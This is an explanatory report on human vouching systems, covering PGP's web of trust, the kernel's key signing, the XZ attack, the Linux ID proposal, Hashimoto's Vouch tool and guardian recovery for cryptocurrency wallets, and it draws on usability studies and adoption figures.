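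People who try PGP have often struggled with it. Whitten and Tygar gave 12 experienced email users 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted message to five members of an imaginary political campaign. Four succeeded, but three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted, one apparently believing the program had encrypted it. Seven encrypted the message with their own public key, so the campaign team could not read it. Another generated a new key pair for each team member, seemingly thinking he could make their keys for them.

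Newer software did not help much. SC Media's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study* reports a later test of Mailvelope, a PGP tool for webmail, in which only one of ten pairs managed to communicate securely.

These studies barely tested the web of trust, though they are sometimes cited as evidence against it. Whitten and Tygar deliberately left signing other people's keys off their list of essential tasks, and they had signed the campaign team's keys in advance. Their participants failed at the steps that come before vouching.

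*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (2022) provides the best evidence on actual use. It covers 81.6 million emails and 37,089 users at a large university over 27 years. Only 5.46% of users had ever used PGP or S/MIME, a rival standard in which an authority normally issues the certificates. Senders signed 2.8% of the emails and encrypted 0.06%, about 49,000. If users had adopted these tools independently of one another, the chance that two picked at random had both used one would be only about 0.3%.

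Users were six times as likely to use S/MIME as PGP, so institutional attestation did better than peer vouching here. But even S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates encrypted only 3.36% of their emails to each other on average. They had authority-issued certificates and each other's keys, so better vouching would not have led them to encrypt more. They may have encrypted so little because setting up several devices was a nuisance (people who used more than one email program encrypted less) or because they had little to keep secret.

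Braun and Oostveen's survey is the best source on the separate issue of low use of key signing among people who do encrypt. They emailed 200,000 addresses taken from published keys and received usable answers from about 3,700 current and former PGP users. Nearly 95% were men. More than half (58%) worked in computing or telecommunications, so the group was as likely as any to understand key signing.

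About half of respondents said they signed or verified other people's keys, yet only about 15% of published keys carried a signature. Braun and Oostveen infer that many users check keys but never publish a signature. The size of the gap is uncertain because the question combined signing with verifying and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. The explanation is still plausible, because checking Viktor's key protects Nadia's own messages, while publishing a signature on it mainly helps strangers who want to write to him.

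When asked why they did not sign or verify keys, 47% of respondents said they had nobody to communicate with through PGP, 23% saw no need and 17% did not fully understand signatures. Among people who had abandoned PGP, 72% gave having nobody to communicate with as a reason. The lack of other users therefore explains more of the low uptake than misunderstanding does, at least among people technical enough to have published a key. It holds back both encryption and key signing.

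Braun and Oostveen estimate that PGP had perhaps 550,000 active users in 2016. They reached this number by discounting keys with dead email addresses, assuming four keys per person, and subtracting former users, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### A committed user gives up

None of these figures measures how often people accepted a stranger's key because of a chain of signatures. The key servers could not record this, since users made the decision on their own computers. A personal account by Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, provides a little evidence.

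Valsorda writes in *I'm giving up on PGP* that he travelled two hours by train to get his first signature from a member of the core. He later got one from the core's best-connected key, attended key-signing parties on more than one continent and organised a couple himself. Yet he received at most two encrypted emails a year and had never used the web of trust to validate a key. He suspected that the people who wrote to him had simply taken the most convincing key from a server.

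This is one man's experience, but he had done everything the system's users were supposed to do. If chains of signatures rarely helped someone so well connected, they probably helped most users even less.

Valsorda also complained that the web of trust made his own security worse. Signatures belong to a particular key, so an owner who replaces the key has to collect them all again. The more effort owners have put into gathering signatures, the more tempted they are to keep using a key that may have leaked. Valsorda wanted to replace keys often and have a different one on each device. He moved most of his private conversations to Signal and WhatsApp.

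Signing a key also reduces privacy. A commenter on LWN's *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019) recalls a speaker objecting that the web of trust publishes a map of who knows whom, since a signature suggests that two people met on a known date. Such a map could endanger the activists and journalists among PGP's intended users.

### The flooding of the key servers

The main network of key servers copied every upload to every server and never deleted anything, because its designers wanted no government to be able to remove a key. The servers also let anyone attach a signature to anyone's key without the owner's consent.

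In June 2019 somebody exploited this by attaching between 55,000 and 150,000 signatures to each of the keys of a few prominent PGP developers, according to Schacht and Kieseberg. Neal (2019), writing for Sequoia, a newer PGP program, explained that anyone fetching one of these keys had to download tens of megabytes instead of tens of kilobytes. Software could fail to process a key that large, leaving it unusable.

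The trust rule still worked, giving the junk signatures no weight because nobody had rated the keys that made them. The attack worked because the servers accepted and passed on signatures before anyone had judged them. Neal thought it was basically impossible to repair the servers while keeping them compatible with existing software.

GnuPG's developers responded in July 2019 by changing the program's default settings so that it ignored other people's signatures on any key it fetched from a key server. Users could switch the old behaviour back on, but a normal installation no longer collected the signatures that GnuPG's trust rule required.

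A new server, keys.openpgp.org, had opened shortly before the attack. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, one of the developers whose keys the attacker had flooded, recommended it in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, but noted that it did not distribute signatures that other people had added to a key. *Signed GPG keys and keyservers* (2019) describes a group of colleagues who met to sign each other's keys. One of them signed a colleague's key and uploaded it so that everyone in the room could fetch the new version. When they downloaded it again, they found that the server had removed the signature.

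Some people in the field did not regret losing the signatures. In *the keyserver is dead long live the keyserver*, Peer Heinlein, who runs the email provider mailbox.org, said that unchecked key signing had few practical benefits and that developers could remove it. Others looked for a fix. Gillmor (2023), in *Abuse-Resistant OpenPGP Keystores*, traced the problem to servers that let third parties add any content to any key. Under one proposed remedy, a server would distribute a signature only after the key's owner had approved it. This would stop the flooding but give the owner one more task.

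Key signing is still used in communities that distribute the keys themselves, such as the Linux kernel developers. The attack ended the system for the general public, few of whom had been using it.

### What messaging apps do instead

Signal and WhatsApp brought encryption to far more people by handling the keys automatically. When someone installs the app, it creates a key pair on the phone and sends the public key to the company's server. When Nadia starts a conversation with Viktor, her app fetches his key from the server and encrypts her messages without either of them having to do anything. Braun and Oostveen compare PGP, which probably gained fewer than a million users in nearly three decades, with WhatsApp, which gained a billion in a few years.

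But because the company vouches for everybody, a dishonest company, or a hacker who controlled its server, could send Nadia a false key for Viktor and read the messages she encrypted with it. Most apps therefore let users compare keys themselves, a step that researchers call the authentication ceremony. In Signal, the two people can meet and scan a code from each other's screens, or read out a long "safety number" over the phone. This is a private check rather than a vouching scheme, because each person checks only their own conversation, nobody publishes a signature, and no third party relies on the result.

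People are poor at this step too unless somebody prompts them. *I Don't Even Have to Bother Them!* (Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reviews the earlier evidence. In one study, 30% of participants scanned the code without error. In another, explaining the threat and the purpose of the check raised success to as much as 90%. Redesigning Signal's screens raised it from 30% to 90% without direct instruction, although the researchers had paid participants a small bonus to think about security. Many who succeeded still did not understand what the comparison was for.

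Vaziripour and colleagues then tried to automate most of the work. In their design, the app posts each user's public key to the user's social media accounts. When two people start talking, the app compares the key from Signal's server with the copies on those accounts. The user only has to confirm that the profiles belong to the right person. An attacker would have to control Signal's server and every linked account at once to substitute a key undetected.

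The researchers tested a modified version of Signal on 21 pairs of people, none of whom had used the app before. Each pair played a parent and an adult child who needed to exchange a tax form, and tried the social media check, the code and the phone call. The social networks were slow to approve the app, so the researchers stored the keys on their own server and made the screens look as if the posts were real.

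Participants found the social media method fast and convenient. They particularly liked that they could check a key without the other person being available, which avoids much of the waiting and asking that made trusted contacts slow. But participants did not see how a public profile could make a private conversation safer, and some distrusted social media companies too much to involve them. The phone call and the code also had drawbacks, and no method was clearly best. A further survey of 421 people examined whether these views held more widely.

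The study is better evidence of convenience than of likely use, because staff helped any pair that sent the tax form without checking keys. They did this so that everyone could try all three methods, but real users who overlook the check have nobody to point it out.

Companies have since begun to automate the comparison without involving social media. WhatsApp introduced a public log of keys in 2023, and Apple added one for iMessage later that year. Each company records every user's current key in a log that it can add to but cannot quietly delete from. A phone can check that the key it receives for a contact matches the log, and the contact's own phone can check that the log shows the right key. A company that substituted a key would have to either record the false key where the contact's phone could find it or show different people different versions of the log, which outside auditors can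 detect.

These logs do not prevent a substitution, but they make it much harder to hide. Users have to do very little, although Apple's customers have to turn the feature on. Neither company seems to have published figures on how many people use the checks. The logs confirm less than Tom did when he signed Viktor's key, because they show only that a key belongs to a particular phone number or account. Nadia still has to find out whether that number or account is Viktor's.

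## Vouching for contributors to software projects

The flooding of the key servers ended PGP's web of trust for the general public, but some programmers kept using theirs. In December 2025 Peter Gutmann, of the University of Auckland, asked on a security mailing list whether anything used the "cobweb of trust". Henrik Ahlgren suggested Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers assemble, and noted that its developers still hold key-signing parties, which many cryptographers now find ridiculous. Funk (2025) added the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

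Both projects produce software that runs on a huge number of machines, so an impostor who slipped in bad code could do great harm. That risk explains why they want some kind of check, but not why vouching has worked for them when it failed for most PGP users.

### The break-in that started the kernel's web of trust

In 2011 intruders broke into kernel.org, the site that distributes the Linux kernel's source code, and its administrators had to decide whom to readmit. That September Anvin (2011), in *kernel.org status*, asked developers to secure their computers, create new PGP keys and get as many colleagues as possible to sign them in person. Anvin allowed signers to check a key by telephone only if they knew the other person well enough to testify in court about who had been on the line.

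Kernel developers therefore had more reason than ordinary PGP users to collect signatures, because they wanted their accounts back. Debian could also help them find signers. Pfaff (2011) pointed out two days later that the project already had an extensive web of trust and a long list of developers who had offered to sign keys, with their locations and email addresses.

The developers disagreed about how much a signature should count. One, Ted, was far more sure of the identity of Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads the kernel project, than of "some random Debian developer" whose identity card somebody had glanced at during a conference. Adrian (2011), who wanted to regain an account, asked whether kernel.org would accept signatures from a few people living nearby or whether he had to catch Torvalds on his next visit to Helsinki. tglx (2011), another kernel developer, answered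 that even Torvalds's signature would show only that the key was probably Adrian's and would not be a "free ticket" to an account.

The administrators still use signatures only to establish whose key it is, and then decide separately whether that person should have an account.

### How a developer joins

Kernel.org gives accounts to maintainers, who look after part of the kernel and decide which changes to accept, and to a few other prominent developers. According to *Getting a kernel.org account*, applicants must explain why they need an account and send a PGP key that at least two account holders have signed. The administrators extremely rarely make exceptions. Applicants can look for signers at conferences or on a map of developers willing to sign.

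Signers declare "I have worked with this person and I vouch for their identity", and are not supposed to inspect passports. This standard is close to the one Ted preferred in 2011, and it has practical advantages over a quick identity check at a conference. A forged document doesn't help an applicant nobody has worked with. The signer also has little more to find out, after months of reading the applicant's code and arguing about it by email.

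People who cannot travel may use a video call. Each signer must already have met the applicant or worked with them for some time. The call goes as follows:

1. The applicant sends the signers the key beforehand.
2. The signers insist on a working webcam. They identify the applicant by appearance or by talking about work they have done together.
3. The applicant reads the key's fingerprint aloud, and the signers compare it with the key they received.
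4. Each signer signs the key and emails it back.

The administrators warn signers about deepfakes because a place in the kernel's web of trust is valuable enough to attract impostors. A signer who has never met the applicant depends heavily on the conversation. Much kernel development happens on public mailing lists, so an impostor could study years of patches before the call. Questions about private exchanges would probably be a better test than questions about public work.

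Regular contributors who do not need an account can still submit a key to the project's public keyring. *Kernel developer PGP keyring* sets a lower threshold of one signature from somebody already in the keyring, so that a chain of signatures links every key to Torvalds's. The project publishes diagrams of these chains. It asks developers to email their signed keys directly because it no longer relies on public key servers for signatures.

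Torvalds's position at the centre removes much of the work that made PGP hard to use. Nadia, the journalist in the earlier example, had to judge how carefully each person along a chain checked keys. A kernel developer can instead mark Torvalds's key as fully trusted and install a script that fetches updates to the keyring. The script accepts an update only if it is signed with a key that Torvalds or the developer has signed directly. The result is a hybrid in which colleagues vouch for one another, but everyone starts from the same key and gets the keyring from the same place.

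Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports the kernel, maintains that collection largely by hand, and an updated key can take several days to appear. Kleine-König explains in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1* that developers made many of the long-established signatures with SHA-1, which GnuPG no longer considers secure. The change log of *Kernel developers PGP keys* shows that, within a few days, he removed such signatures from a key and Ryabitsev added the keys of three new developers. A developer who loses old signatures may have to find colleagues to sign their key again, and Kleine-König was advertising a key-signing session at a conference in Nice.

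### Who checks the signatures

Torvalds checks the signatures on the requests that maintainers send him to merge batches of changes into the Linux kernel. Brown, in *Zack's Kernel News*, describes a request from Kees Cook, who works on the kernel's security, that had an unfamiliar signature. Torvalds thought the patches looked fine but refused them because Cook had not used his usual key and the new one was not in the kernel.org repository. In April 2026, Torvalds (2026) told another maintainer that he wanted a valid signature "from a key I know", but he did not care that the email address on the key was out of date.

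That last remark suggests that Torvalds seldom needs to follow a chain of signatures. He has dealt with most of these people for years and recognises their keys. The web of trust matters more when someone is new or has replaced a key, and he can then check the new key against the keyring.

People who download the kernel rely on the keys too. Since the break-in, the administrators have assumed that an attacker could take over any of their servers at any time. As Ryabitsev explains in *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, they want users to trust the developers and not the machines that store the code. The developers who make official releases sign them, so users can check that their copy matches what those developers released, even if the server is compromised.

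Ryabitsev writes that "very few people" know how the web of trust works, and he recommends combining it with a simpler method called trust on first use. Under this method, the software assumes that the first key it sees for a person is genuine and raises an alarm if a different one appears later. Kernel.org also publishes its account holders' keys on its site, where GnuPG can fetch them automatically. Many people who check a kernel developer's signature may therefore never directly use anyone's vouch.

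The scheme has lasted in large part because signatures are useful to the people who collect them. Among the PGP users whom Braun and Oostveen surveyed, the most common reason for not signing keys was having nobody to communicate with. A kernel maintainer with two signatures, by contrast, can get an account, and Torvalds may reject good code from a maintainer without a recognised key. Maintainers can ask colleagues for signatures, many of whom they would see at conferences anyway, and asking is less awkward when everyone has had to do it. The Linux Foundation covers some of the cost by paying Ryabitsev and giving maintainers a free hardware device to hold their keys.

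Debian more or less requires signatures, so its high enrolment is weak evidence of how many developers would vouch for each other voluntarily. Its long list of people offering to sign keys is better evidence of willingness, although the list dates from 2011.

### What the XZ attacker got past

In early 2024 an engineer traced a computer's odd performance to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. One of the tool's maintainers had hidden malicious code in versions already released. The maintainer was a fake identity, most likely created by a government. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from the Linux Foundation's identity branch, says the attacker took two years to become a maintainer. Affinidi's *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?* says the attacker spent nearly three years building a reputation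 before the attack.

The attack on XZ Utils shows how far patience can get an attacker. It shows much less about how well the kernel's rules work, because XZ Utils is a separate project and its attacker did not have to get a key signed by two kernel developers. Affinidi presents the attack as proof that the kernel's web of trust is out of date, but the company sells identity software and is helping to build a replacement.

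Those rules might have hindered the same attacker, because somebody would have had to appear on a webcam or at a conference, which is risky for someone using an invented identity. But a government could send an employee, with a genuine passport if necessary. After two years of useful work, colleagues could honestly sign the employee's key, because it would belong to the person they had worked with. They would not be vouching for what that person was planning, and PGP gives them no way to do so.

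Knowing who somebody is can still discourage an attack. The British vouching rules favour accountants and dentists because they have a reputation to lose, and so does a developer whose face and employer are known. That risk deters a disgruntled programmer more than an intelligence agent whose government will protect them.

Identity checks are more useful when someone is lying about who they are. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) mentions the "North Korean developer" problem, in which North Koreans get remote programming work under false names. Such an impostor has to keep up the lie from the first day, and a colleague who knows the real person, or who insists on meeting, can expose them.

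### Linux ID and the First Person Network

In October 2024 Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, asked the members of LF Decentralized Trust for a better way to show that developers were real people with real working relationships. He cited the XZ attack and said he wanted a method that could protect any open-source project without creating a central database of identities.

LF Decentralized Trust sees two faults in the kernel's present system. The signatures must be public to be useful, which exposes who knows whom. The system also takes too much manual work for the foundation's hundreds of other projects, let alone the tens of thousands elsewhere. The proposed replacement, Linux ID, would run on OpenVTC, a software package that lets a project set up its own community of verified members. The First Person Network would connect these communities worldwide, under a cooperative that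 the network's backers formed in October 2025.

Suppose Mei writes drivers for the kernel and Omar is a maintainer who knows her work. Under the proposal, she would join roughly like this:

1. A recognised issuer, such as Mei's employer, a government or the Linux Foundation, gives her a credential confirming that she is a real person. She can use it without revealing her personal details.
2. Mei's and Omar's software exchange identifiers that the two of them use only with each other. This creates a private, encrypted link.
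3. Omar signs a relationship credential, which confirms his connection with Mei. It expires after a set time, and he can withdraw it sooner.
4. The kernel community issues Mei a membership credential.
5. Mei can show that credential to another project, which decides how much weight to give it.

If a community makes sure that nobody can join twice, its membership credentials can also serve as personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real, unique person without revealing who they are.

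Some of this would fix problems that PGP's users complained about. Valsorda disliked having to collect signatures again whenever he replaced a key. Mei's identifier stays the same when her keys change, so Omar's credential would remain valid. The private links would also avoid publishing a map of who knows whom. Expiry dates are less of an advance, since PGP signatures can have them too.

The new software can exchange credentials in seconds, but Omar still has to know Mei well enough to vouch for her, and that takes as long as it did in 2011. The proposal adds institutional attestation, in which an employer or government confirms that Mei is real. Kernel.org's administrators currently tell signers that checking government papers is not the goal, so adopting Linux ID might change what the kernel community checks as well as the tools it uses.

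Keeping the links between developers private could make it harder to investigate an attack. Today anyone can see from the published diagrams which developers signed a suspect's key. If the links are private, the community will need another way to find out who vouched for an attacker.

Glenn Gore, Affinidi's chief executive, does not claim the system would prevent another attack like the one on XZ, and told the Linux Foundation's summit that "it just raises the cost". The company argues that a long history of credentials from several independent issuers is much harder to fake than a modest reputation built up quickly. That is plausible, but the XZ attacker built up trust slowly. Portable membership could also help such an attacker, who could earn a place in a small, trusting project and then use it as an introduction to a more important one.

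### The trial in Napa and the meetings in Prague

The software had its first public trial in February 2026, at a one-day conference on human agency and AI in Napa, California. Affinidi provided a phone app, H2H Connect, that let attendees make contact, swap relationship credentials and send encrypted messages.

The organisers report different numbers of connections. LF Decentralized Trust counted 200 attendees, over 650 new connections between people and over 250 between people and AI agents. Affinidi gives the same attendance but only 251 "peer-to-peer connections", along with 148 relationship credentials. Somebody may have mislabelled a number, since Affinidi's 251 is very close to LF Decentralized Trust's count of connections with AI agents. LF Decentralized Trust also reports more than 30,000 encrypted messages in a single day, or about 150 per attendee, which probably includes messages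 the software sent automatically.

By Affinidi's count, people exchanged fewer credentials than there were attendees, even though trying the app was part of the event's appeal. The company stresses that the attendees had no training, so the trial is some evidence that the app is easy to use. The trial didn't test whether people would rely on the credentials, because nobody had to use them to decide whether to accept a stranger's code.

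Promoters and kernel developers described the project's progress differently. LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026), which gave advance notice of a session that week with senior kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, described the credentials as already "being implemented" to replace the old system. Affinidi's later account describes Linux ID as "still being explored". A Harvard group whose engineers drafted the specification for relationship credentials also took part in a workshop with kernel maintainers. Applied Social Media Lab's *asml presents at the linux foundation summit week* (2026) reports that the maintainers recognised how deep the problem was and that the approach had promise.

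Reactions on the kernel community's social network were less enthusiastic. When Leemhuis posted extracts from the plan there, someone asked whether it was just PGP's web of trust, a 30-year-old idea. Leemhuis had not looked into it closely enough to say.

Even people who want to leave PGP expect the move to be difficult. In December 2025, Foxboron started a discussion on the same network about how Linux projects might leave PGP. One participant, evidently Ryabitsev, replied that an established web of trust is hard to replace because, as with Facebook, everyone else is already on it. He hoped to have a replacement within a couple of months and a way out of PGP by the middle of 2026. Another participant thought a project needed only a signed list of which key belonged to which maintainer. That person said many maintainers had kept the same key for over ten years because people treat a key as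 an identity.

The promoters aimed to have a version ready for the kernel's maintainers to review at the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October 2026. The summit is invitation-only (*Call for topics for the 2026 Maintainers Summit*). Reed and colleagues had scheduled a talk for the day before at a larger kernel conference in the same city, with a demonstration meant to show that the system was ready for kernel.org to adopt.

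The maintainers do not seem to have announced a decision, so it is unclear whether they accepted, rejected or postponed the proposal.

### Vouch and low-quality AI contributions

Most open-source projects are too small to interest a foreign government. A more common problem is contributors who submit AI-generated changes they don't understand. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch to deal with this.

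In *Vouch*, Mitchell Hashimoto (mitchellh on GitHub) argues that writing a change used to take enough effort to put off most unqualified people. AI tools removed that barrier by letting anyone produce plausible-looking code, which maintainers still have to spend time reviewing. He proposes that trusted members of a project vouch for people before they may contribute.

The tool keeps its records in a single text file with one username per line. A minus sign in front of a name means that the project has denounced that person, and a short reason may follow. On GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, anyone with permission to change the project's code can add a name by writing "vouch" in a comment. Writing "denounce" has the opposite effect. When somebody submits a change, the software looks up the author in the file and can close the request automatically. Each project chooses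 how strict to be:

| Author of the change | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Vouched for | stays open | stays open |
| Not on the list | closed | stays open |
| Denounced | closed | closed |
| Existing collaborator or bot | stays open | stays open |

Users of Hashimoto's software vouch that an account has behaved sensibly or seems likely to. They need not know whose account it is, whereas people who sign a kernel developer's key confirm who the developer is. The software does not try to detect AI-written code, and a person with a vouch can submit as much of it as they like unless a collaborator denounces them.

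The tool avoids one of the main weaknesses of trusted contacts and public key signing, in which the voucher did the work and other people got the benefit. Here the voucher and the relying party are on the same team, and are often the same person. A maintainer takes a few seconds to write a comment vouching for a contributor and gets help with the project in return, while withholding a vouch leaves the maintainer with fewer bad submissions to read.

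Newcomers bear more of the burden. Before, a stranger could submit a good fix and have it judged on the code alone. Under the strict setting, the stranger must first persuade a collaborator to vouch for them, or the software may close the request before anyone reads it. Hashimoto lets each project decide how people earn a vouch, so one project could ask only for a friendly introduction while another could require knowing a maintainer personally. A denunciation can also be harsh. The list is public if the project's files are, and one of Hashimoto's sample reasons for denouncing someone is "Submitted AI slop".

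Projects can also import each other's lists, which Hashimoto hopes will grow into a web of trust across open-source software. One vouch could then get an honest contributor accepted by many projects, but mistakes could spread too. Suppose a project accepts everyone on ten other projects' lists, and an attacker has a 5% chance of fooling any one of the ten. If the ten judge independently, the attacker has about a 40% chance of getting onto at least one list (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An unfair denunciation could spread the same way and shut someone out of projects they had never approached.

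Hashimoto calls Vouch experimental and says Ghostty uses it. He recommends sharing lists only among projects with similar values, which would limit the damage from careless vouching but not from a patient attacker. The XZ attacker, for example, had become a maintainer. As a maintainer of a project that used Vouch, the attacker could have vouched for any number of accomplices, and every project that imported the list would have let them in.

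## Recovering cryptocurrency keys through guardians

Cryptocurrency owners can seldom undo a mistake, whereas a software project that trusts the wrong person can remove the bad code afterwards. A wallet, which may be an app or a small device, holds the private key that controls the money, and anyone who can sign with that key can spend it. No company can reset the key as Facebook could reset a password, so recovery is impossible unless the owner arranged for it beforehand (Chatzigiannis, Chakraborty and Ahmed, 2025).

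Losses from lost keys are large, though nobody can measure them exactly, because a lost coin looks the same as one its owner is saving. *Uncovering Impact of Mental Models towards Adoption of Multi-device Threshold Crypto-Wallets* (Mangipudi, Desai and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 4 million lost bitcoins, about a fifth of all those in existence. Blockworks' *Safe social recovery eases private key management* gives an estimate of $1.92 billion in lost ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Experts lose keys too, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun an election after losing a key.

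Blessing and colleagues suggest that trusted contacts did poorly in experiments because the accounts were worth little. Wallets are a good test of this explanation because, if they are right, people with savings at stake should be much keener to enlist their friends.

Most owners use a simpler safeguard. They write down and hide a list of 12 or 24 words from which any wallet can regenerate the key. But a fire can destroy the paper, and a burglar who finds it can take the money at once. Guardian schemes are meant to remove both dangers by relying on people, devices or companies named in advance. Designers have built these schemes in two main ways.

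### Splitting the key into pieces

The older approach is to split the key so that any *k* of *n* pieces restore it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, but a line through only one point can slope in any direction.

Suppose the key is 5, and any two of three friends should be able to restore it. The owner's software picks a random slope, say 3, and works out 5 + 3*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. Numbers wrap around at 11, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so the results 8, 11 and 14 become 8, 0 and 3. Ann receives the 8, Ben the 0 and Cleo the 3.

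Ann and Cleo can recover the key without Ben. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3, the line goes from 8 to 3. On this clock that is a rise of 6, since 8 + 6 = 14, which wraps to 3. A rise of 6 in two steps means a slope of 3, so one step back from Ann's point gives the key, 8 − 3 = 5. Ann alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the 11 possible keys fits her piece with exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely.

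For a threshold of three, the software adds a squared term with its own random number, and so on for higher thresholds. Real keys have nearly 80 digits, but the arithmetic is the same.

Because the pieces rebuild the original key, anyone who collects enough of them can spend the money immediately, and the owner gets no warning. To cancel a friend's piece after a quarrel, the owner must move the money to a new key and hand out new pieces.

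### Letting guardians approve a new key

Ethereum made a second design possible because it can run smart contracts, programs stored on the network that control money according to fixed rules. In a smart-contract wallet the program holds the money and keeps a note of whose key it currently obeys. Guardians can change that note without ever having a piece of the key. In 2020 recovery in Argent, the best-known wallet of this kind, went roughly like this:

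1. The owner named guardians while the wallet still worked.
2. After losing the phone, the owner installed the app on a new one, which had a new key, and contacted the guardians.
3. Half of the guardians, rounded up, had to approve the new key, for example two of three or three of five.
4. The contract locked the wallet for 36 hours. Argent sent the owner a text message and an email, and an owner who had not asked for a recovery could cancel it.
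5. If nobody cancelled, the contract began to obey the new key.

The waiting period serves the same purpose as Apple's delay. Argent later lengthened it to 48 hours for one type of wallet. An owner can replace a guardian without moving any money.

*Cryptographic Key Recovery for Cryptoasset Custody and Financial Technologies* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) argues that restoring the old secret and transferring control to something new are too different to judge by the same standard. Of the 77 recovery systems it reviews, 38 restore the secret, 16 transfer control and 16 do some of each.

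### Buterin's argument and the first guardian wallets

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, argued for guardians in a January 2021 essay on why social recovery wallets needed wide adoption. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Promotes Social Recovery Wallets to Help Retrieving Funds* reports that he thought cryptocurrency would struggle to reach the general public if the response to losses was long tutorials and an occasional sarcastic "sorry for your loss". Guardians would let people avoid relying on a piece of paper or a company. He thought owners could reduce the risk of collusion by choosing guardians who did not know one another.

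Buterin also argued that guardians were more convenient than the main alternative, a multisig wallet, which requires several keys for every payment. With guardians, the owner pays with one key as usual and needs other people only in an emergency. However, he writes in *Ethereum Social Custody* that he keeps most of his own funds in a multisig wallet, as does the Ethereum Foundation.

Few wallets offered guardians. Argent and Loopring did so on Ethereum, and *Digital Inheritance in Web3* (2023) puts the usual number of guardians at three to seven. The phone maker HTC had a wallet that split the key among five contacts and needed three of them to recover it. Polkadot and Kusama, two other networks, built a recovery feature into the network itself.

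Naming a friend as a guardian took some effort. Argent's *How to add a guardian* explains that the friend must have an Argent wallet on Ethereum and approve the request. The owner must then confirm it, wait 36 hours and pay a network fee. Both people therefore had to use Argent, and the same requirement that both people join limited PGP's adoption.

Argent soon stopped requiring owners to have a friend as a guardian. Every wallet created in its app since 30 March 2020 has started with a guardian run by Argent, an automated service that checks the owner's email address and phone number. Owners may remove it, but they must always keep at least one guardian. Under the half-rounded-up rule, an owner who adds nobody else depends on Argent alone to approve a recovery.

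When a wallet's only guardian is a company, the company alone vouches for the owner. *Sovereign Social Recovery Mechanism*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, objects that such a wallet is no different from letting the company keep the key. That goes too far, because the company could not take the money without starting a recovery that an alert owner could cancel.

The word "guardian" has since drifted further from its original meaning. On Starknet, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, a guardian resembles a bank's fraud department more than a friend. ConsenSys Diligence's *Argent Account & Multisig for StarkNet* (2023) describes a typical guardian as a monitoring service that must co-sign most payments and refuses those that look suspicious.

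### How many people have guardians

Nobody seems to have published the figures that would measure adoption well: the number of wallets with any guardian, the share of guardians who are other people, and the number of completed recoveries. Mangipudi, Chatzigiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 Recovery Mechanisms and User Preferences*, write that the use of recovery methods remains unclear despite the rapid growth in wallets. Only one of the 77 systems in Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State's review had evidence from real operation, and that was a tool for investigators.

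This is surprising, since smart-contract wallets keep public records from which an analyst could probably count recoveries. Counting human guardians would be harder, because an address does not show whether it belongs to a friend or to the owner's second phone. Argent even advertised "(anti-)social recovery", in which owners rely only on their own hardware wallets or other accounts.

The published totals count downloads and accounts, not people who use guardians. ChainSecurity reports over 2 million downloads for Argent. Dune's *Wallet Report v2*, an analysis of blockchain data to mid-2025, finds that people and companies created more than a million smart-contract accounts in one week of July 2024 and about 120,000 a week by spring 2025. It does not report how many of these accounts had guardians, and one person can open many accounts.

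The best partial count comes from a report on a bug. In June 2020 the security firm OpenZeppelin noticed that anybody could start a recovery on an Argent wallet with no guardians, because Argent's rule required approval from half the guardians, and half of zero is zero. OpenZeppelin's *Argent vulnerability report* (2020) counted 329 wallets in immediate danger and another 5,513 without guardians that would become vulnerable when their owners updated. Argent replied that most of the second group dated from a trial version and had never been used.

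Argent began warning the owners at risk the next day. Three days after OpenZeppelin's report, 13 of the 329 wallets had gained a guardian. Most of the others were probably abandoned, since only 74 held any money. Even if all 13 were among those 74, fewer than one in five owners whose wallets held money had added one.

Three days is a short time, and the 74 wallets don't show how people would protect their life savings. The 329 wallets together held about 162 ether, or just over 2 ether for each wallet with money in it, plus some other tokens. The episode also can't give an adoption rate, because OpenZeppelin did not report how many Argent wallets existed. It does show that owners who had joined before the company supplied a guardian often had none.

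### Choosing guardians

Mangipudi, Desai and colleagues surveyed 357 wallet owners, who on average had put about 30% of their savings into cryptocurrency. More than 80% were concerned about losing money through a lost or stolen key, yet most used wallets that kept the whole key in one place.

The researchers then showed respondents two short videos about wallets that divide control among several devices or servers. Afterwards 54.7% were willing to switch and slightly under 40% were not. The share who would actually switch is surely lower, because the videos presented the new wallets favourably and respondents only had to say they would switch. These wallets mostly relied on the owner's devices and the company's servers, and here too people leaned towards institutions, with 60.8% preferring a few reputable servers to a larger number.

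There is less evidence on asking friends. The best comes from a field study described by Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, in which each of 18 participants gave five people one physical piece of a secret and later had to collect three of the pieces. The method was practical, but arranging to get the pieces back could take days or weeks. The participants were students and the secret protected nothing, so the study tested logistics but barely tested trust.

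Few people have friends who understand cryptocurrency wallets. Magma Collective's *What the Ethereum community would like to see* reports on an anonymous survey and interviews with people from six wallet and software projects, conducted for a planned recovery app. Prospective users wanted to choose friends much less technical than themselves as guardians, and some of those friends had no wallet. One interviewee said that anyone able to use a command line did not need social recovery. The people who could most easily set up guardians therefore felt the least need for them, and those who needed help were unlikely to find the app.

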